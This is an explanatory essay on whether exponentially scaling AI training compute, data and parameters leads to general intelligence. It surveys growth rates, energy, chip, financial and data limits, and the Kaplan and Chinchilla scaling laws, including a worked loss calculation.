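# Exponential scaling of AI models: does it lead to general intelligence or only narrow competence?

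## What is being scaled, and what is the disagreement?

Exponential scaling in AI means multiplying the resources that go into the largest models by a roughly constant factor every year. Developers have done this for more than a decade with computing power, data and the number of adjustable values inside the model. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from text to produce text. They have become far more capable over the same period, and researchers disagree about where this leads. Some expect systems that match people across most intellectual work, perhaps within ten years. Others expect systems that have impressive but limited skills and still lack abilities a house cat has.

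### From raw text to finished assistant

Most companies disclose little about how they make their leading models. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of making it. The model is small compared with those of the largest companies, but it went through the same main stages.

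The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out spam, adult material, repetitive text and languages other than English removed about 85% of them, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then added academic papers, computer code, mathematics pages and encyclopedia articles. To choose the proportions, it trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their results to predict which mixture would work best. The final dataset contained 5.9 trillion tokens (the units of text a model reads and predicts, usually words or parts of words), about three quarters of them from web pages.

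The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 1.39 for a probability of one in four and 0.69 for one in two. The pretraining loss is the average error on text the model has not seen, and lower is better.

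Olmo 3 went through 5.5 trillion tokens in this way. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, so the training compute (the total number of operations, counted in FLOP) was roughly 10<sup>24</sup>, a one followed by 24 zeros. The largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2025, a hundred times Olmo 3's compute, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed.

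Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. The Olmo team then trained it further in two short stages, the first on data rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and the second on long documents mixed with the same kind of material. In post-training, the model first imitated worked answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This last step works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains in *Will scaling work?* (2023) that if a model solves one problem in a hundred, training can reward those successes and the success rate can rise.

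*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining text. The team spent 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour, and post-training took about nine of those days. It still had a large effect. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 43.8%, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a version with a longer run of reinforcement learning, scored 96.2%. The team used different test formats for the two models, so the gap does not cleanly measure what post-training added.

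Some of that gain comes from inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference reasoning makes with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and justified that answer. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

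### Exponential growth and the logarithmic axis

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, which is about the recent rate for the largest models. Starting from 1, it reaches 5, 25, 125, 625 and, after five years, 3,125. On an ordinary chart, the first few points sit close to zero and the last is far above the rest. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100, and the six points fall on a straight line.

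Charts of AI progress often put compute on a logarithmic axis and a test score on an ordinary one, which makes a straight line easy to misread. Suppose a model starts at 1 unit of compute and gains five points for every tenfold increase. The first five points take 9 extra units, the next five take 90, and the five after that take 900. The score climbs steadily over time as long as compute keeps multiplying every year, but flattens once compute stops multiplying. It is an open question whether real ability behaves like this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) allows for anything between linear and exponential growth in ability as compute grows exponentially, and a test score capped at 100% cannot show which is right.

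### "General", "narrow" and "animal-like"

The disputed goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, splits the idea into two axes. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

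| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, the voice assistant | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the grammar checker | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | none |
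| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

"Narrow" does not mean weak, since AlphaFold outperforms every human at one task. A general system is assigned a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may perform much better on a few. The last column is out of date. Morris and colleagues rated the models of September 2023 as only "emerging" in mathematics, but Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 AI had constructed a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force.

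The framework has only two categories for breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. More important for the present dispute, Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills, but they do not require it to do anything physical. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also sets a cognitive standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

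Researchers who compare AI with animals have other abilities in mind. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) says that animals and humans learn new tasks very quickly, understand how the world works, and can reason and plan. "Animal-like" here therefore means able to learn from few examples, understand the physical world, and plan and act in it. Understanding the world and planning in it depend on what LeCun calls a world model, a system that predicts what will follow from the present state of the world and an imagined action. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposed testing for animal-like abilities with an "embodied Turing test" that would differ by species: an artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees.

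Animal-like intelligence is not a low level in the table, because a cat can cross a cluttered room but not write a paragraph, while a system that writes excellent paragraphs may be unable to cross the room. One system could therefore rank above most professionals on the DeepMind scale and below a cat on LeCun's. People disagree about whether the abilities on the DeepMind scale can advance far without the animal-like ones. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that a body is necessary for general intelligence, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. That is weak evidence, since until recently there was nothing else to observe. Morris and colleagues accept that physical experience may turn out to be needed for some cognitive tasks, but they do not make it part of their definition.

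### The two positions

Those who expect general intelligence note that the same basic recipe has kept yielding more capable models through enormous increases in scale. They see no particular reason for progress to stop just short of human ability, or at it. They also think the technology poses a different kind of problem from earlier software, because its abilities emerge from training instead of being programmed, and nobody can reliably predict which ones will appear or when. Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, think that AGI may come within reach in the next decade or less. They calculate that if recent trends held for ten more years, the effective compute available (raw computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) would grow by a factor of ten billion. However, they consider it equally possible that the current approach will run into its limits by the end of the decade.

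LeCun is the best-known advocate of the opposite view. A Turing Award winner, he worked for 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist and then founded AMI Labs to pursue a different approach, so he has a financial interest in the answer, as Google DeepMind does on the other side. He grants that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but he thinks they don't understand the physical world and that more text and chips won't change that. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he told an audience in Paris that no machine can do what a house cat does. In April 2026 he would say only that researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). There are also milder reasons to doubt the optimists. Bengio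 and colleagues describe a plausible scenario for 2030 in which progress stalls, leaving systems that quickly do work that takes people hours but are still unreliable and cannot robustly learn new skills.

### The chain of claims

The argument from exponential inputs to general intelligence has four steps, and each can hold while the next one fails:

1. Compute, data and parameters will keep growing.
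2. That growth will keep lowering the error with which models predict text.
3. Lower error will bring new abilities.
4. Those abilities will be broad, and will carry over to tasks unlike the ones in training.

Patel presents the disagreement over these steps as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. On the first step, the Skeptic worries about data. He takes an AI that can write a scientific paper as the minimum, estimates that training it would take about 10<sup>35</sup> operations, and concludes that this would require 100,000 times more text than seems to exist. The Believer answers that models will generate their own training data. Bengio and colleagues judge continued exponential growth technically feasible until around 2030 and report that experts disagree about what comes after. LeCun's argument hardly depends on this step, since he would expect the same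 failure even with unlimited text.

The second step is the least disputed. OpenAI predicted the performance of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Genewein and colleagues also consider such extrapolations highly predictive over a limited range, though they cite cases where simple formulas failed.

The third step is less certain, because nobody wants next-token prediction for its own sake. The Believer argues that prediction forces models to understand, because a model has to capture something of the gene-centred view of evolution to continue a passage from *The Selfish Gene*. The Skeptic replies that a compressed record of other people's knowledge is not the same as the intelligence that produced it. Even if the Believer is right, prediction error is only loosely related to ability. Bengio and colleagues give the example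 of adding large numbers, where models improved abruptly once users prompted them to work step by step.

People disagree most about the fourth step. Patel's Believer cites the finding that training on code improves reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that models extract something common to both. His Skeptic complains that popular tests reward memorised facts. More recent evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems in early 2026 that answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture or reasoning about physical space. They add that most of the evidence on reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming. LeCun's objection also applies to this step and is stronger. He says the missing abilities concern the physical world, and he thinks no quantity of text leads to them.

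The chain describes only pretraining, but by 2026 a growing share of improvement came from post-training and inference compute. Olmo's jump on MATH, for example, did not come from a larger base model or a longer pretraining run. A plateau in the second step would therefore not end progress by itself, but further progress would depend more on methods that are less certain to work beyond problems with checkable answers.

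### Scaling alone, and scaling plus new methods

Many apparent disagreements come from confusing two claims. The first is that scaling up today's methods will be enough for general intelligence, and the second is that scaling will be enough if methods also keep improving. In his most quoted statement, from a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun denies that human-level AI will come "by just scaling up LLMs". Patel, who leans towards thinking scaling will work, put 70% on AGI by 2040. His estimate is compatible with LeCun's statement because it assumes algorithmic progress and better hardware as well as scaling.

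Figures that seem to measure only scaling often include gains from new methods. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, and roughly a factor of three of that comes from better algorithms. Extending the trend assumes that researchers will keep finding such improvements.

Even when the two claims are separated, people disagree about whether the new methods will build on language models or replace them. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) holds that closing the remaining gaps requires advances beyond scaling alone, and suggests that these could come from combining today's large models with world models and learning through a body. LeCun went further at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, where he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence at all, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers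 une intelligence humaine* (2026). Patel gave his other 30% probability to a similar outcome, in which language models and anything roughly like them fail.

New methods do not always clearly favour one side. In 2023 Patel's Skeptic could say that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning improves a model's underlying abilities. Two years later, systems trained to reason at length solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. People who had said that larger pretraining runs would not be enough could see this as confirmation, as could people who had said that language models would keep improving.

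## How fast are the inputs growing, and how long can that last?

The first step in the chain, continued growth in compute, data and parameters, is the easiest to check against records, though outsiders can measure some inputs far better than others. Most of the measurements come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *AI scaling* pages draw on a database of more than 3,700 models, and its *AI data centers* pages use satellite images and building permits.

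| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5-fold | 5 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Size of training datasets | 2.5-fold | 9 months | recent years | Bengio and colleagues |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5–6 months | one year | Epoch AI |
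| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Electrical capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | 10 months | since mid-2024 | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending of five big technology companies | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 2023 to early 2026 | Epoch AI |

### How good the measurements are

When a developer publishes a model's parameters and training tokens, as the Olmo team did, anyone can work out the training compute. For closed models, estimators rely on clues such as the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold growth in training compute a year, which over four years means 256 to 1,296 times as much. The largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models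 are scarce after early 2025, and Anthropic says that outsiders usually overestimate its training compute. Fivefold growth is therefore well supported up to early 2025 and partly an assumption since then.

Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute for models trained since 2018. Each year, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, ran them 1.5 times as long, and bought chips that were 1.4 times as fast. Together, these give about 3.6-fold annual growth, less than the headline rate, which covers a different period. The increase in training time is the least sustainable of the three, because no company can keep making its training runs 50% longer every year.

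The figure for data is an average across models, and many of their developers disclose little about the data they used. Leading companies rarely disclose parameter counts either, so nobody can measure parameter growth directly. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in compute by the 2.5-fold growth in data gives a rough estimate that parameters double every year. The true rate could be quite different, partly because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

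Chip sales are easier to count, because the sellers publish their revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the largest seller, shipped 422,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90% range of 356,000 to 501,000. The estimates for Google's and Huawei's chips are less certain. New computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT sharply increased demand for hardware, but its growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

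Running a model depends on more than raw arithmetic, so the capacity to run agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) could grow 4.6-fold in a year when arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The data-centre growth rates are based on two years of data from a handful of record-setting sites. Epoch AI found that from 2019 to 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their cost and power use doubled annually, so growth at single sites has since sped up.

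Money is the best-documented input. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to spending reported in the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and spending has since exceeded that curve. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Charles Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by those companies, excluding Oracle, in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from companies like these. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

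### Four more years at the same rate

If training compute grows fivefold each year, it will be 625 times larger after four years. Starting from Grok 4, a training run would then use about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Other projections for 2030 use different multiples. Bengio and colleagues give two in the same document, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold, which correspond to three and five years of fivefold growth.

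The energy needed grows more slowly than the compute, because chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year, or 3.8-fold over four years, so the run would take about 160 times as much energy as Grok 4's. xAI's Colossus cluster needed around 300 megawatts in its earlier form. Assuming Grok 4 used all of that, the new run would need nearly 50 gigawatts, the output of some fifty nuclear reactors, if it took no longer than Grok 4's. If runs kept lengthening by half each year, it would need only about 10 gigawatts, but a three-month run would become a fifteen-month one. Ten gigawatts is within the range of 4 to 16 that Bengio and colleagues give for the largest runs in 2030. Projections of this size therefore depend on very long runs, and a developer that spends fifteen months on one model risks finishing behind a rival that started later with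 better chips.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current leading training run costs about $500 million. A dollar buys between 30% and 50% more computing power each year, so a run with 625 times the compute would cost 130 to 220 times as much, or roughly $65 billion to $110 billion. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026.

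Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, which is close to the extrapolated figure. The analysis tested whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI notes that this is faster than the growth of mobile phone adoption in the 1980s (twofold a year) or human genome sequencing between 2008 and 2015 (3.3-fold). It expected electricity to run short first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

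### Electricity

The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. No single site is close to 10 gigawatts yet, but one could get there in a little under three years if the power capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to doubt that compute will keep growing at its current rate. xAI built the first version of Colossus in 122 days, but clusters of that size usually take one to two years, and very large data centres take one to three. Meta's planned Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. If each step up in size takes longer than the last, yearly growth slows even when every project succeeds. The record for electrical capacity had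 not shown this slowdown by September 2026, though two years of data would not reveal a gradual one.

The tenfold gap in TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, which relies on a study by the insurance broker Howden, appears to be between growth rates, so it may not indicate a national shortage. Demand from American data centres has risen 19% a year since 2000, while the grid has expanded 2% a year. Data centres accounted for about 5% of the grid in 2025, so a 19% rise takes up about 1% of total capacity, half of what the grid adds in a year. The actual margin is smaller because other users also want more electricity and the largest AI sites are growing far faster than 19%.

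The more immediate power shortage is local. In Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin argues that data centre campuses go up faster than grid upgrades and government approvals. Developers have found ways around this. Anthropic is putting $3.4 billion into gas turbines on its own sites, and a company can also spread one training run over several locations. Cutting waste would help less. Nvidia estimates that about 30% of the power entering data centres does not go to AI work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to rebuild AI data centers* (2026). Eliminating all of that waste would yield 1.4 times as much useful power, equal to about six months of growth at the rate training power has been doubling.

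Bengio and colleagues think current American construction can probably support training runs of around 10 gigawatts, and do not expect energy to stop compute growth before 2030. That seems reasonable for the long-run version of the extrapolation, but would not hold for the 50-gigawatt version.

### Chips

A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so supply in 2030 depends largely on what manufacturers decide now. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that customers were still asking for more.

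Forecasts for the end of the decade conflict. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that chip production could allow a run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, ten times what current growth requires, if investment holds up. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, is less optimistic in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was quoted earlier. Dylan Patel expects the tightest constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. He also predicts a severe shortage of memory chips, but thinks the United States will manage to supply the electricity.

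Training compute has been growing fivefold a year and the supply of new chips only 2.5-fold, a mismatch that would be a problem even if the factories kept to schedule. The largest developers have kept ahead by running chips longer and taking a larger share of them. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that, allowing for better chips, the company's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

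OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. They also need the same chips for both training and serving existing customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, and the price of renting chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

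### Finance

Capital spending has grown 1.7-fold a year, and the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold. Together these imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which roughly matches the growth in chip sales. Once the leading companies can no longer enlarge their share, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI spending in 2027. Four doublings would bring that to $16 trillion, around 15% of the world's present output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

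Financial analysts expect capital spending by the large cloud companies to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast then reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays near that level until 2030. Analysts have reason to be cautious about extrapolating an unprecedented boom, so the flat forecast may reflect their caution more than the companies' plans.

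The companies' capital spending already exceeds the cash their operations generate. Epoch AI found that this cash was growing only 23% a year and projected that capital spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found that the five companies had spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending with cash from its operations. The firms remain profitable because their accounts spread the cost of equipment over its life, but further growth increasingly depends on reserves, loans and new shares.

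Loans have been available so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys computing equipment to lease to Anthropic for five years. The chip supplier Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of this. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the unguaranteed debt, which also ranks behind the guaranteed debt for repayment. Google gave similar support to the $15.2 billion of loans for the buildings.

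Epoch AI infers that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the unguaranteed $4.5 billion suggests that some lenders will trust an AI company's future revenue. But the arrangement is harder to extend to trillions of dollars, because the guarantors are also suppliers that profit from the build-out. A fall in demand would cut their sales just as lenders called on their guarantees. In a November 2026 Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. Customers look more committed, since none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed in the summer planned to reduce their AI budget.

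### The stock of human text

Chips and power stations take time and money to build, but AI companies can hardly influence how fast people write new text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and say that training sets are approaching that limit. Even Olmo 3's dataset held more than half that amount.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates a much larger stock, roughly 300 trillion tokens of public human text. That figure adjusts for quality and for reuse, since repeating text a few times is almost as useful for training as adding new text. The paper projects that the largest training sets will match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The two estimates differ thirtyfold, but with training sets growing 2.5-fold a year, the larger stock would last less than four years longer.

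Repeating text too often stops helping, and so does enlarging a model without adding training text. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models of 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on between 10 million and 100 million words, going over the text ten times. Larger models fitted the training text more closely, but their scores on tests of other material rose only up to a point and in several cases then fell. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. The best size depended on the test. Grammar scores levelled off early, while knowledge of the properties of everyday concepts kept improving with size, perhaps because it depends more on memory.

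The team also found a partial remedy. They built models that pass each token repeatedly through the same block of parameters, which adds computation without adding parameters. With 10 million words, such a model averaged 46.2 across the three tests, against 45.1 for the best ordinary model. The gain stopped at 16 passes. These experiments used tens of thousands of times less text than Olmo 3, so they are better evidence of how the problem arises than of where it would begin for a leading model.

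Developers can also train on other kinds of data, such as video. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video could supply 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> tokens, at least a hundred times their figure for good text. But a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and developers would need new techniques to extract as much from video as from text.

The other way around the shortage of text is synthetic data, which models generate themselves. It works best where a program can check the result. A model proposes many solutions to a problem in mathematics or programming, the checker discards the wrong ones, and the rest become training material. Developers trained the recent reasoning models on millions of these solutions. The method eases the shortage of text but requires more compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six.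 If only one attempt in ten passes the check, producing the data therefore takes over three times as much computation as training on it.

Creative writing, strategic planning and the framing of scientific hypotheses have no such checker, so errors can enter the training set. Each new model can then learn the previous model's errors and add its own, a danger that Bengio and colleagues describe as model collapse. Some researchers hope to train separate models as checkers for these fields, but that remains largely theoretical. Synthetic data has eased the shortage in mathematics and code, and whether it can do so in other fields depends partly on how well skills learned in those two carry over.

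### Which limit comes first

In 2024 Epoch AI named electricity as the constraint on growth, but its answer has since changed. Its report *AI in 2030* still finds it feasible for compute, investment, data, hardware and energy to keep growing until 2030. The most credible causes of an earlier slowdown, according to the report, are a loss of confidence among investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. By May 2026 Epoch AI had shifted its emphasis to spending, arguing that compute growth at the leading companies would have to slow within a few years unless AI transformed the economy.

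That later view is more persuasive. Local power shortages are already delaying projects, but companies can often pay to get around them, and partly do the same for text, as long as they have the money. The fivefold trend could end without any physical shortage, once the largest developers have taken most of the available chips and total spending less than doubles each year. That could happen before 2030, depending on how evenly the leading companies divide the remaining supply.

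Compute would keep growing after that, but more slowly. If spending levelled off at a little over $1 trillion a year, as analysts expect, better chips would still make each year's purchases 30% to 50% more powerful than the last. The computing power sold each quarter would then double about every two years, instead of every nine months, as it does now.

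## What does multiplying the inputs buy?

Developers will probably keep multiplying their inputs for a few more years, even if the pace drops. The most reliable result is a lower pretraining loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many finished training runs, that relates this loss to parameters, data and compute. The best-known ones rest on power laws, in which multiplying an input by a given factor always shrinks the error by the same proportion. If doubling the parameters cuts the error by 5%, doubling them again cuts the remaining error by another 5%.

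### The case for bigger models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out the scaling laws that first guided the industry. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion.

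When the other inputs were plentiful, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The loss was also proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, so ten times the compute, used in the best way, multiplied it by 0.89. That relation held over a hundred-millionfold range of compute. The proportions of the network hardly mattered, and a design with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The models did somewhat worse on books and Wikipedia than on web pages, but as they grew, they improved about as much on each.

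The team then worked out how best to use more compute. Larger models learned more from each token, so the team recommended training a very large model and stopping well before it had finished improving. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Leading developers took a similar approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

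### The case for more text

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the best balance between model size and training data in three ways. First, it trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, it fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Loss fell and then rose as size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size for that budget. Third, it fitted a single formula to all the results.

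All three methods led to nearly the same conclusion, that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be roughly 3.2 times larger and trained on 3.2 times as much text.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the result is best when the decline ends just as the training data runs out. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, measuring the loss partway through a long schedule makes short runs look worse than they would with a schedule matched to their length. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes that later researchers identified. Kaplan's models were small, and the team did not count the parameters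 that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model.

Hoffmann's team tested its advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. The comparison is flawed because the team had also switched to a better method of adjusting the parameters, and because Chinchilla, with four times as much training text, was more likely to have seen some test material. Still, neither difference is likely to explain most of such a broad lead.

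Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but it minimises only the cost of training. Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. A developer that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on more tokens, because each answer then costs less to produce.

### The formula and a worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

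L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

| Symbol | Meaning | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| L | predicted pretraining loss | |
| N | number of parameters | |
| D | number of training tokens | |
| E | the floor: the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data | 1.6934 |
| A and a | the size of the error from having too few parameters, and how fast it falls as N grows | 406.4 and 0.3392 |
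| B and b | the size of the error from having too little data, and how fast it falls as D grows | 410.7 and 0.2849 |

Training compute, C, is about 6ND because each token takes about six operations per parameter: two for the prediction and four for calculating the adjustments.

For Chinchilla, C is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.3392 gives about 4,772, so the parameter term is 406.4/4,772, or 0.085. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.2849 gives about 2,887, so the data term is 410.7/2,887, or 0.142. Adding both terms to the floor of 1.693 gives a loss of 1.92. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 14.6%.

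If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term falls to 0.058 and the data term to 0.102, while the floor stays the same. The loss falls to 1.85, and the typical probability of the correct token rises to 15.7%.

Ten times the compute has therefore cut the loss by only 3.5%. But it has cut the reducible part, the distance above the floor, by 30%, from 0.227 to 0.160. Each tenfold increase removes a similar share of what remains, so the first lowers the loss by 0.067, the second by 0.047 and the third by 0.033.

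The formula also shows how to balance parameters and tokens. With compute fixed, adding parameters means using fewer tokens, and the best split is the point where a small shift either way no longer lowers the loss. Under that split, N grows in proportion to C raised to the power b/(a + b), which is one half if the two exponents are equal. This helps explain a puzzle in Kaplan's advice, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Kaplan's team found that the loss falls faster with more data than with more parameters, yet recommended spending mainly on parameters. Because data has the stronger effect, it needs to grow less than parameters for both errors to shrink together.

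### The corrected constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit by Hoffmann's team. Without the original data, they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of points on a chart in the team's paper. The published constants described these runs poorly. The constants also implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla and its other two methods supported that figure. The stated uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

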